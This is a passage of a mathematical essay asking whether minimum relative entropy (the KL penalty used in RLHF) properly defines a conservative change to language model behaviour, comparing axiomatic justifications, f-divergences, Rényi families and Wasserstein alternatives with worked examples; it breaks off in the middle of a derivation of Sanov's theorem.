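# Is minimum relative entropy the right definition of a conservative change to model behavior?

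## What does it mean to change a model as little as possible?

Relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. People who train AI language models use it to keep training from changing more than they intended. They usually want one particular improvement, such as fewer insults or more accurate summaries, and want the model to behave otherwise much as it did before. A common way to make the second requirement precise is to choose, from all the models that would show the improvement, the one with the least relative entropy from the original. The "KL penalty" in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods for training a model on people's judgments of its answers, is based on this principle. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the penalty as the most popular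 restraint of its kind, used in most RLHF implementations as of 2026.

For this purpose, a language model is a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt, and running the model means drawing one response at random from that distribution. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) similarly defines a language model as a distribution over all finite strings from some alphabet. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a model a policy, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Developers measure change from a reference model, which is usually a frozen copy of the model that training started from, according to *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026).

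On this view, a model changes only when the probabilities of its outputs change. Two networks with different weights count as the same model if they give every response the same probability, and a tiny adjustment to the weights counts as a large change if it moves those probabilities a lot.

### Measuring the change

Fix a prompt, and write $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for the probability of response $y$ under the reference model and $\pi(y)$ for its probability under the new one. The relative entropy of the new model from the reference model is

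$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Relative entropy is the average, over responses drawn from the new model, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each response is under the new model than under the original. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two models give every response the same probability. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

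Suppose the reference model gives a response from some set one time in ten, and developers rule out every other response. If they leave the odds within the set alone, each remaining response becomes ten times likelier, so the relative entropy is log 10, or about 2.3 nats. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, considers a gentler change, in which a system that recommends one of two options with 90% probability is moved to an even split. This takes about 0.51 nats. The figure rises as the original probabilities become more lopsided, to 1.61 nats from a starting point of 99% and 2.76 from 99.9%.

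Practitioners often speak of "KL distance", though, as Lambert points out, relative entropy is not a distance in the mathematical sense. For one thing, the order of the two distributions matters. The formula above averages over the new model's responses, and writers on language models mostly call it the reverse direction. The forward direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, averages over the reference model's responses instead. (Usage varies: *Probe with Participation Trophies* has "forward" for the formula above.)

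The choice of direction matters most when training removes a response or adds a new one. If a reference model gives three responses with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and training removes the third, leaving the others at 2/3 and 1/3, the reverse KL divergence is log(1/0.9), or about 0.11 nats. The forward divergence is infinite, because it averages over a response that the new model can no longer produce. If the new model instead gives any probability to a response that was impossible under the reference model, the reverse divergence is infinite, while the forward divergence can be finite. KL penalties use the reverse direction, so they penalize new behavior much more heavily than lost behavior.

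Relative entropy also violates the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. In Park's two-option setting, moving from 99% to 90% has a relative entropy of 0.14 nats, and moving from 90% to 50%, measured from 90%, adds 0.51. The total is about 0.65 nats, while the direct move from 99% to 50% has a relative entropy of 1.61. A developer who resets the reference model after each round of training can therefore record a series of small changes that amount to a large one.

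### Three statements of one problem

To define the least change that achieves a goal, we need to express the goal as a number. Let the reward $r(y)$ be a score for how well response $y$ does what the developers want.

The most literal version of the problem is to minimize relative entropy subject to a required average. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) introduced this form to language models. The user lists some features of text and the average each should have. For example, every text should be about sports, and half of all texts should mention a female character. The method aims for the distribution that meets these requirements with the least relative entropy from the original model. No single text can satisfy or violate the 50% requirement, since it concerns the whole distribution. If the original model gave every text the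 same probability, the method would reduce to the maximum-entropy principle that the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957.

Alternatively, one can fix a KL budget $\Delta$ and maximize average reward over distributions whose relative entropy from the reference model is at most $\Delta$. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian et al., 2024) studies this version and compares it with best-of-n, a simpler method that draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward.

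The version with a KL penalty has no hard limit. It maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\beta$ works as a price: an extra nat of change is worth making only if it brings at least $\beta$ units of average reward. A large $\beta$ keeps the new model close to the reference model. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained language models on this objective at OpenAI, and it is the basic training objective of RLHF.

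### The exponential tilt

A short calculation solves all three versions. Start with a required average reward $m$. Attach a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ to that requirement and another, $\mu$, to the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1:

$$L = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \lambda\Big(\sum_y \pi(y)r(y) - m\Big) - \mu\Big(\sum_y \pi(y) - 1\Big).$$

At the minimum the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ is zero:

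$$\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1 - \lambda r(y) - \mu = 0.$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$, and choosing $\mu$ so that the total comes to 1, gives

$$\pi_\lambda(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\lambda r(y)}}{Z(\lambda)}, \qquad Z(\lambda) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\lambda r(y)}.$$

This is the exponential tilt of the reference model, which multiplies each probability by an exponential of the reward and then rescales. We choose $\lambda$ so that the average reward equals $m$. Relative entropy is strictly convex in $\pi$, so every other distribution with average reward $m$ has higher relative entropy.

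For the penalized objective, the same steps give $r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \beta - \mu = 0$, and the solution is the same tilt with $\lambda = 1/\beta$. With a budget, the multiplier on the limit $\Delta$ replaces $\beta$, and the solution is again the tilt. Yang and colleagues prove the budget case and observe that the solutions for all budgets form a single one-parameter exponential family.

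As $\lambda$ grows along that curve, the average reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under the current tilt, and the relative entropy rises at $\lambda$ times that rate. Each attainable average therefore corresponds to one budget and one value of $\beta$, and a developer can specify any of the three and get the same result. This correspondence fails only at the far end of the curve, where all the probability is on the top-scoring responses and a larger budget has no further effect.

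*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) contains a derivation of the tilt that needs no calculus, and Lambert gives it too. Write $\pi^*$ for the tilt with $\lambda = 1/\beta$. Rearranging the penalized objective yields

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term on the right is the same for every $\pi$. The second is zero at $\pi = \pi^*$ and negative everywhere else, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. Any other model falls short of the optimal value by exactly $\beta$ times its relative entropy from $\pi^*$.

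The tilt multiplies each response's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, so two responses with the same reward keep the same odds relative to each other, however strong the tilt. This is perhaps the plainest sense in which the change is conservative. For an all-or-nothing requirement such as "every text is about sports", Khalifa and colleagues show that the solution is to drop the texts that fail and rescale the probabilities of the rest.

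Return to the three responses with reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and give them rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta = 1$ the factors are $1$, $e$ and $e^2$. The products are 0.600, 0.815 and 0.739, which sum to 2.154, and dividing by that sum gives new probabilities of about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The average reward goes from 0.5 to 1.06, at a cost of about 0.30 nats. (The forward direction gives 0.27.) Other values of $\beta$ lead to other points on the same curve:

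| β | Response with reward 0 | Response with reward 1 | Response with reward 2 | Average reward | Relative entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

The first 0.07 nats of relative entropy raise the average reward by about a quarter of a unit, and the last 1.24 nats raise it by only 0.41. The middle response's probability rises at first and then falls, because strengthening the tilt makes a response more likely only while its reward is above the current average.

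The developers could also reach an average of 1.06 by leaving the middle response at exactly 0.30 and shifting probability from the worst response to the best, ending at 0.32, 0.30 and 0.38. The relative entropy of this rival from the original model is 0.311 nats, compared with 0.297 for the tilt. The difference, 0.014 nats, equals the relative entropy of the rival from the tilt. This is an instance of what Khalifa and colleagues call the Pythagorean identity, which holds for every distribution that meets the requirement. Measured by relative entropy, the rival is slightly less conservative than the tilt, though some people might well think it more conservative because it leaves the probability of one response unchanged.

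A budget and a matching penalty have the same optimum, but they behave differently in use. If the developers double every reward and keep $\beta$ at 1, they get the row for $\beta = 0.5$, and the relative entropy rises from 0.30 to 1.06 nats. With a budget of 0.30 nats, doubling the rewards would not have changed the result. Ziegler and colleagues had the related problem that training runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different relative entropies. For some experiments they therefore adjusted $\beta$ during training, by at most 2% at a time, to hold the relative entropy at a target. The target was 6 nats for a model trained to continue stories in vivid language and 10 nats for cheerful language. With reward models fitted to 5,000 human comparisons, labelers preferred the results to the original model's text 86% of the time for vivid language and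 88% for cheerful language.

Budgets and penalties can also differ in how they distribute change across prompts. Yang and colleagues set a separate budget for each prompt. A penalty with one $\beta$ for all prompts is equivalent to a budget on the average change, so the model may change a lot on prompts where reward is easy to gain and hardly at all on others.

### From responses to tokens

The definition of relative entropy has a sum over all possible responses, and there are infinitely many. Nobody can compute it exactly for an ordinary neural language model, as Amini and colleagues note. What makes it manageable is that models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of a response $y$ of length $T$ is a product of conditional probabilities,

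$$\pi(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$ and the final token marks the end of the response. The reference model factors in the same way, so the logarithm of the ratio between the two is a sum with one term per token. Now average over responses from the new model, and at each position average first over the next token, holding the earlier ones fixed. The result is the chain rule for relative entropy:

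$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

Sequence-level KL, the relative entropy between distributions over whole responses, is the expected sum of the per-token KL values. The earlier tokens at each position are sampled from the new model, so positions count in proportion to how often the new model reaches them. If a change has a KL of 1.61 nats at a position that one response in a hundred reaches, it adds only 0.016 nats to the total.

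The total also depends on response length. Ziegler and colleagues trained on 24-token continuations, so their 10 nats came to roughly 0.4 nats per token. Over a 1,000-token response, the same budget would allow an average of 0.01 nats per token.

In practice, developers estimate relative entropy by sampling responses from the new model and adding up the log ratios of each token's probability under the new and old models. An estimate from a few samples can be negative, even though relative entropy is never negative. Amini and colleagues reduce the noise in this estimate by computing the exact relative entropy over the whole vocabulary at each sampled position.

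An accurate estimate can still lead to incorrect training. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) examined several common ways of putting the estimate into the training code and found that some give a biased gradient, so training does not optimize the stated objective. In one of them, the gradient of the KL penalty averages to zero, so on average the penalty does not pull the model toward the reference model. This matters for any evidence from trained models, because two groups that both report "a KL penalty" may have applied quite different constraints.

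### How training uses the penalty

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes RLHF in three steps. Contractors first write good answers to prompts, and the developers train a language model to imitate them. Contractors then rank four to nine answers to the same prompt, and the developers use the rankings to train a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people will prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to score well with the reward model, while a KL penalty at every token discourages departures from the model trained in the first step. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward model's score usually comes only at the end of the response. In the textbook's account, the usual reason for the penalty is that the reward model makes mistakes, which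 a policy that maximizes only the score may exploit.

The KL penalty does more than guard against mistakes in the reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that a model trained only for reward has its optimum in the last row of the table above, with all the probability on the single best response. This would be true even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, and hardly anyone wants a model that always gives the same answer. For Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty was also part of the task. They asked labelers to judge only style and relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic.

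Real training only approximates the tilt. In an experiment with a small model and a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the reward the ideal tilt would get at each relative entropy. After two million training episodes, their model's reward was still well below that estimate, but longer training closed most of the gap.

The method is older than its use on large language models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) called it "conservative fine-tuning" and took the objective from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent seeks reward while staying close to a prior policy. They trained a small network on melodies from 30,000 songs, then rewarded it for following rules of music theory, with a KL term to keep it close to the original network. The share of notes in excessively repeated runs fell from 63% to almost nothing, and listeners rated the new melodies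 more pleasing.

Their second experiment, on strings that encode molecules, had more mixed results. The share of valid molecules rose from 30% to 36%, but the average drug-likeness score fell from 0.68 to 0.42, even though the reward included it. The tuned network tended to generate simpler molecules with more carbon. Jaques and colleagues attribute this partly to the rewards for validity and ease of synthesis, which are easy to obtain with simple strings, and partly to the original network, which already gave carbon a high probability.

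A chemist might hesitate to call that a conservative change, even though the training objective included the term that is supposed to make it one. The derivation of the tilt doesn't resolve this, because it assumes that change is measured by relative entropy and would hold even if that were a poor measure. There are axiomatic arguments for using relative entropy, and there is now a good deal of experience with trained models. What would make minimum relative entropy the right definition of "conservative", and how could we test whether it is?

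## What justifies relative entropy over other measures of change?

The best-known argument for relative entropy is about beliefs. Suppose a forecaster has a probability distribution over tomorrow's weather (the prior) and then learns that some average differs from what the prior implies. Many distributions fit the new information, so the forecaster needs a procedure for picking one. In *Axiomatic Derivation of the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (1980), Shore and Johnson listed conditions for such a procedure and argued that the only one that meets them all is to pick, from the distributions that fit, the one with the least relative entropy from the prior. The argument carries over to language models if the reference model replaces the prior and the required reward replaces the new information, though the conditions may then be less reasonable.

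### The Shore–Johnson axioms

The *uniqueness* axiom requires a single answer, so two forecasters with the same prior who hear the same news should end up with the same distribution.

*Invariance* means that the answer must not depend on how anyone labels the outcomes. A forecaster who works in Celsius and one who works in Fahrenheit should agree on the chance of frost.

*Subset independence* means that news about the relative odds within one group of outcomes should not change the relative odds within a separate group. If the forecaster learns that any rain tomorrow will probably be heavy, she should revise the odds of heavy rain against light rain, but not the odds of cloud against sun if the day stays dry.

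Suppose the prior treats the weather in Oslo and Lima as independent, and one report arrives about each city. *System independence* requires that revising the two distributions separately give the same result as revising the joint distribution.

A version of the proof by Caticha and Giffin (2006), in *Updating Probabilities*, makes it fairly easy to see what each axiom contributes. Subset independence forces the measure of change to be a sum with one term per outcome. Invariance then restricts each term to a function of the ratio between the new and old probabilities, weighted by the old one. In the notation for language models, the measure must have the form

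$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)$$

for some convex function $f$. Statisticians call measures of this form f-divergences. Both directions of relative entropy belong to the class, along with many other measures.

System independence picks out one of them. Let each outcome have two parts, $a$ and $b$, which are independent under the reference, and let there be a required average for $r_1(a)$ and another for $r_2(b)$. Write $t$ for the ratio of new to old probability. Setting the derivative to zero, as in the derivation of the exponential tilt, gives

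$$f'(t) = \mu + \lambda_1 r_1(a) + \lambda_2 r_2(b).$$

For the two parts to stay independent, $t$ must be a product $t_a t_b$, with one factor for each part. So $f'$ must turn a product into a sum, and among continuous functions only the logarithm does that. This gives $f(t) = t\log t$, apart from terms that don't affect the minimum, and the measure is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The forward direction fails because it has $f(t) = -\log t$, and its derivative $f'(t) = -1/t$ does not split into a sum. On this reading, the axioms support the direction that KL penalties already use.

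The original proof had a gap that matters for language models, whose outputs form a discrete set. Johnson and Shore (1983), in *Comments on and correction to "Axiomatic derivation of the principle of maximum entropy"*, acknowledged that their axioms do not imply the result in the discrete case. They repaired the proof by adding an axiom that the prior stays unchanged if the new information is consistent with it. A developer would presumably welcome this axiom, since it means a model that already meets the requirement should stay as it is.

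*Why Least Squares and Maximum Entropy?* (Csiszár, 1991) derives relative entropy in a different way. Its basic postulates hold if and only if the update procedure minimizes some measure of distance from the prior. One further postulate restricts the measure to f-divergences, and another restricts it to Bregman divergences. A Bregman divergence uses the tangent to a convex function $\varphi$ at each outcome's old probability. It sums, over all outcomes, the height of $\varphi$ above that tangent at the new probability. With $\varphi(p) = p^2$ this is the sum of squared differences, so least squares minimizes a Bregman divergence.

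f-divergences and Bregman divergences have different advantages. Take the three responses from the previous section, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and forbid the third. Every strictly convex f-divergence leads to 2/3 and 1/3, which keeps the remaining responses at odds of two to one. Least squares adds 0.05 to each and ends at 0.65 and 0.35, which changes their odds even though the request was only to forbid the third response. Bregman divergences let developers add requirements in stages. Suppose developers first require that every text be about sports, then keep that requirement and add that half the texts mention a female character. They reach the same model as if they had imposed both requirements at the start, even though they measure the second change from the first round's model.

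Relative entropy has both properties, and comparing second derivatives shows that it is the only divergence that does. For an f-divergence, the second derivative with respect to a new probability $p$, with old probability $q$, is $f''(p/q)/q$. For a Bregman divergence it is $\varphi''(p)$, which does not involve $q$. The two can agree for all $p$ and $q$ only if $f''(t)$ is proportional to $1/t$, which again gives $t\log t$.

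### Agreement with Bayes and Jeffrey

Any rule for revising beliefs should also agree with the rules people already trust. The standard one is conditioning, or Bayes's rule, which discards the outcomes that contradict an observed event and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Caticha and Giffin derive it from minimum relative entropy, and credit P. M. Williams with first doing so in 1980. They require a joint distribution over hypotheses and data to give the observed data probability 1, and find that the distribution with the least entropy relative to the old one is the old one conditioned on the data.

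The philosopher Richard Jeffrey generalized conditioning to uncertain evidence. Someone who glimpses a cloth by candlelight may become 70% confident that it is green. Under Jeffrey's rule, the person assigns the new probabilities to the colors and leaves all probabilities conditional on each color unchanged. Caticha and Giffin obtain this rule from the same calculation, using a distribution over the data instead of a known value.

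Language model developers make requests of this kind. Suppose a model answers a certain prompt in French 10% of the time and in English otherwise, and the developers want an even split. The minimum-relative-entropy change raises the share of French answers and leaves the distribution of answers within each language unchanged. As in Park's two-option example, the relative entropy is 0.51 nats, however many different answers each language has.

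This agreement does not favor relative entropy over other f-divergences, because they all lead to Jeffrey's rule in such cases by the same convexity argument. Conservatism can also be defined without measuring distance. Dietrich, List and Bradley (2010) derive both Bayes's rule and Jeffrey's from two axioms. Responsiveness requires the revised beliefs to incorporate what the person has learned, and conservativeness requires beliefs that the new input does not address to stay the same. Some other ways of measuring error do not lead to Jeffrey's rule. According to *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II* (2010), minimizing the inaccuracy of one's beliefs does not yield the rule unless one assumes that conditional probabilities stay fixed.

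Minimum relative entropy covers cases that Jeffrey's rule does not, but its answers in those cases are less reliable. Grünwald and Halpern (2002), in a paper also titled *Updating Probabilities*, compared both methods with what a person would believe after conditioning on a full account of how the information arrived, including what the informant might have said instead. They found that Jeffrey's rule matches those beliefs under a condition they state exactly, while minimum relative entropy matches them only in essentially trivial cases. Their examples include the Judy Benjamin problem, in which news about one territory makes a lost soldier more confident of being in the other. This is a serious criticism of minimum relative entropy as a theory of belief. It has less force for model behavior, because a developer's requirement is a decision about what the model should do, and there is no hidden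 informant to reason about.

### From beliefs to behavior

Some of the axioms are harder to justify for model behavior than for beliefs. Uniqueness, for example, matters for beliefs because people with the same evidence should agree. It is mostly a convenience for a developer, because if two models both met the requirement with equally small changes, either would do.

Subset independence seems at least as natural for behavior as for belief. If developers ask for politer refusals, they do not expect the model to give different answers when it does answer. The axiom preserves the relative probabilities of those answers but allows the overall refusal rate to change.

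The doubtful requirement is invariance, which says that relabeling the outcomes shouldn't affect the result. A weather forecaster has good reason to accept it, because labels carry no information about the weather. But a language model's outputs are sentences with meanings, and developers who ask for a small change usually want those meanings to change little.

System independence is harder to judge, partly because it has two readings, and whether relative entropy is unique depends on which one we adopt.

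### Uffink's objection

In *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, Uffink (1997) reviewed the proofs that only the maximum entropy principle is consistent. He concluded that they contain flaws or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions, and that a wider class of rules, which maximize Rényi entropies, also meets the reasonable part of the consistency requirements.

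Jizba and Korbel (2018), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, trace the disagreement to one step in Shore and Johnson's treatment of system independence. Shore and Johnson start with independent priors for two systems and separate information about each, then assume that the revised joint distribution must be the product of the two revised distributions. Jizba and Korbel argue that the axiom doesn't require this. If separate reports on Oslo and Lima don't mention a link between the cities, a link may still exist. Without the extra assumption, which they call strong system independence, a whole family of measures satisfies the axioms.

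Caticha and Giffin write the family in a form that includes a reference distribution. Up to notation, the measure to minimize is

$$D_\eta(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\eta(\eta+1)}\left[\sum_y \pi(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\eta} - 1\right].$$

As $\eta$ approaches 0 this becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and as $\eta$ approaches $-1$ it becomes the forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. So the weaker reading does not determine the direction in which to measure relative entropy. The whole family satisfies that reading because a power of a product is a product of powers. If an analyst already knows that two systems are independent and considers only joint distributions in which they are, fixing the distribution of one system only rescales the problem for the other.

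A small calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose a model's answers to some prompt are formal or informal with equal probability, and short or long with equal probability, independently. The developers want 70% formal and 70% short. Every measure in the family must deliver those two percentages, but the combinations can differ:

| Measure | Formal and short | Formal and long | Informal and short | Informal and long |
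|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy (η = 0) | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| η = 1 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

With relative entropy, tone and length stay independent. With $\eta = 1$, 83% of informal answers are short, compared with 64% of formal ones, so the change has introduced a link between tone and length that nobody requested.

Caticha and Giffin accept that the weaker axiom leaves a family of entropies, indexed by $\eta$, and try to narrow it. First, they argue that $\eta$ must be the same for every system. If a system on Earth and one in a distant galaxy called for different values, no single value would work for a joint inference about both. The same argument applies to any other system paired with the distant one, so all must share its value. Second, they choose $\eta = 0$ on empirical grounds, because statistical mechanics works as a theory of inference with that value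 and has succeeded for essentially every system at or near thermal equilibrium.

Not everyone accepts this. Jizba and Korbel present a two-qubit quantum system and the momenta of particles from proton collisions as cases for using other members of the family. *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2025) recommends dropping the standard form for strongly correlated systems, where strong system independence often fails. *Learn your entropy from informative data* (2025) adds the axiom that a completely uniform distribution should reveal nothing about the parameter, and arrives at Rényi entropy.

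Caticha and Giffin's last step appeals to the success of thermodynamics, which is not much of a reason to choose a training penalty for language models. But I think the objection from Uffink and his successors is also weaker here than in physics. They worry about mistaking ignorance of a correlation for evidence against one, whereas developers are choosing a distribution rather than estimating an unknown one, and a new correlation between tone and length is a further change to the model. Strong system independence is therefore a reasonable requirement for a definition of conservative change, and with it the argument for relative entropy holds if one also accepts invariance.

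### Outputs with meanings

Invariance means that relative entropy depends only on the probabilities, and stays the same if the outputs trade places. Here is an invented illustration. A reference model writes long answers with 20 places where it chooses "big" or "large" with equal probability, each time independently. After training, the new model always writes "large". Each place adds ln 2, and the total is 20 ln 2, or 13.9 nats. A different round of training leaves the synonyms alone but raises the probability of a seriously harmful response from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. The relative entropy is

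$$0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.0001} + 0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.9999} \approx 0.036 \text{ nats}.$$

By this measure, the change in vocabulary is about 380 times as large as the hundredfold increase in harm. The vocabulary change would exceed the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for cheerful language, while the harmful change would use less than 0.4% of that.

The second figure is small partly because the harmful response is rare to begin with. But because of invariance alone, the figure would be the same if the response that went from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 were a harmless turn of phrase.

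One defense of relative entropy is that meaning belongs in the reward, where developers can penalize a harm they care about, or in an added requirement that the harm's probability not rise. This is reasonable, but it requires developers to think of the harm in advance, and much of the appeal of a conservative change is that it should protect against harms nobody thought of. Another defense is that the exponential tilt changes the odds between two responses only if their rewards differ, so an ideal optimizer would not standardize on "large" unless the reward favored that word. This is true, but reward models do favor some styles over others, and when a reward slightly favors certain words, the resulting changes can use up most of a fixed KL budget.

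### Measuring change between kinds of behavior

The simplest remedy is to sort responses into classes that matter, such as refusals, correct answers and harmful answers, and measure change between the classes. Park's example of a system that recommends one of two options already works this way, since only the recommendation counts, however it is worded.

The chain rule splits relative entropy into a part between classes and a part within them. With $c$ for the class of a response,

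$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_c \pi(c)\log\frac{\pi(c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c)} + \sum_c \pi(c)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid c)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid c)\big).$$

In the illustration, all 13.9 nats of the synonym change fall in the second sum and all 0.036 nats of the harmful change fall in the first. Keeping only the first sum therefore ranks the harmful change as larger, as most people would want.

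But the penalty then excludes every change within a class. If "correct answers" is one class, the model can become rude, or give one memorized answer every time, without increasing the penalty. Developers could keep the second sum with a smaller weight, but the weight would have to be below about 1/380 for the harmful change to count as the larger of the two. With a weight that small, the penalty would do little to stop the model from settling on whatever wording the reward model scores highest.

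Someone also has to choose the classes, and a harm without its own class will be hidden inside a larger one. A language model gives the probability of each token directly, but the probability of a class is a sum over a vast number of responses, so developers would need extra computation to estimate it by sampling.

Both measures lead to the same model for requests whose reward depends only on the class. In that case the ordinary tilt already preserves the odds within each class, so the second sum is zero.

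### Distances that use meaning

The other remedy keeps every response distinct but makes some changes cheaper than others. Optimal transport treats a distribution as a pile of probability, and the distance between two distributions is the least total cost of reshaping one pile into the other. If moving a unit of probability from $y$ to $y'$ costs $c(y, y')$, the transport distance (also called the Wasserstein distance) is

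$$W(\pi_{\text{ref}}, \pi) = \min_{P}\sum_{y,y'}P(y,y')\,c(y,y'),$$

where $P$ ranges over all plans that start from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and end at $\pi$. With a low cost between "big" and "large", the change of vocabulary becomes small.

*Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL penalty with a transport distance. In its motivating example, models name the animal in a picture, and the reference model puts most of its probability on "cat". The most likely answer is "kitten" for one new model and "table" for another. Relative entropy is infinite for both, because they give some probability to words that have none under the reference, while the transport distance is smaller for the "kitten" model.

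They compare the two models' next-token distributions at each position, and weight each replacement of one token by another by the distance between the tokens' embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the reference model. Exact transport over a whole vocabulary would be too slow, so they add an entropy term that allows a fast iterative solution, consider only each token's 512 nearest neighbors, and keep only the 128 most probable tokens from each model, plus the sampled token. They subtract the resulting penalty for each token from the reward, much as one would subtract a KL penalty. A training step takes 2.5% longer than with KL.

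Using a transport distance has a drawback beyond the extra computing time. Without the entropy term, maximizing average reward minus $\beta$ times the transport distance moves all the probability of each reference response $y$ to whichever response $y'$ has the highest value of $r(y') - \beta c(y,y')$, where $c(y,y')$ is the distance between the two responses. In the earlier example, three responses have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. If every pair of different responses is 1.5 apart and $\beta = 1$, all the probability of the worst response moves to the best one, because the gain of 2 exceeds the penalty of 1.5. The middle response would gain only 1, so its probability stays where it is. The new probabilities are 0, 0.3 and 0.7, whereas the exponential tilt gave 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The transport penalty has eliminated what was the most common response, but a distance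 above 2 would have left its probability unchanged. The entropy term softens these jumps, but it does not restore the tilt's smooth reweighting or the axioms that support it.

Transport distance also does not automatically rank harmful changes above synonym swaps. In the illustration, the synonym change moves half the probability at each of 20 places, so its total is 10 times the distance between "big" and "large". The harmful change moves 0.0099 of the probability, so it counts as larger only if the distance from an ordinary response to the harmful one is more than about 1,000 times the distance between the synonyms. Embedding distances are unlikely to differ by that much. Words that appear in similar contexts also tend to have similar embeddings. "Increase" and "decrease" appear in very similar contexts, so swapping them could count as a small change even in medical advice about a dose,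 where it should not.

Na and colleagues report that, with GPT-4 as the judge, a 2-billion-parameter model trained with their transport penalty beat one trained with the KL penalty in 61% of comparisons on summaries and 62% on dialogue. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the win rate on summaries was 53%. These win rates measure the quality of the answers, however, and a model can win more comparisons while changing more. A more direct comparison is between the penalties themselves, which had a correlation of 0.917 during training on summaries, with the transport penalty usually the more lenient. So for most tokens in ordinary text, including meaning in this form makes fairly little difference to which changes count as large.

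## When is the minimum-relative-entropy change the one to expect?

Large-deviations theory, the branch of probability that studies very unlikely averages, leads to relative entropy without the axioms in the previous section, which a person can accept or reject. Suppose a random process runs as usual and, by luck, produces an unusual average over many trials. This could happen in many ways, but the most likely is the one with the least relative entropy from the process's normal behavior, and nearly all the probability lies close to it.

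### Counting the ways to reach a rare average

If you roll a fair die 100 times, the average will usually be close to 3.5. An average of 4.5 or more is possible, and we can estimate its probability by counting. There are about 6.5 × 10⁷⁷ possible sequences of 100 rolls, but if we record only how many times each number comes up, there are fewer than 100 million possibilities.

Let $Q(k)$ be the probability of face $k$, here 1/6, and let $P(k)$ be the share of the $n$ rolls that show it. Stirling's approximation for factorials gives the number of sequences with shares $P$:

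$$\frac{n!}{\prod_k (nP(k))!} \approx \exp\Big(-n\sum_k P(k)\log P(k)\Big).$$

Each of these sequences has probability $\prod_k Q(k)^{nP(k)}$, which equals $\exp\big(n\sum_k P(k)\log Q(k)\big)$. Multiplying the two gives

$$\Pr(\text{shares } P) \approx \exp\big(-n\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)\big).$$

Many different $P$ have an average of at least 4.5. But the number of possible $P$ grows only as a power of $n$, while the probability of each one falls exponentially, so for large $n$ the $P$ with the least relative entropy dominates the total. This is Sanov's theorem. For a set $S$ of possible shares,

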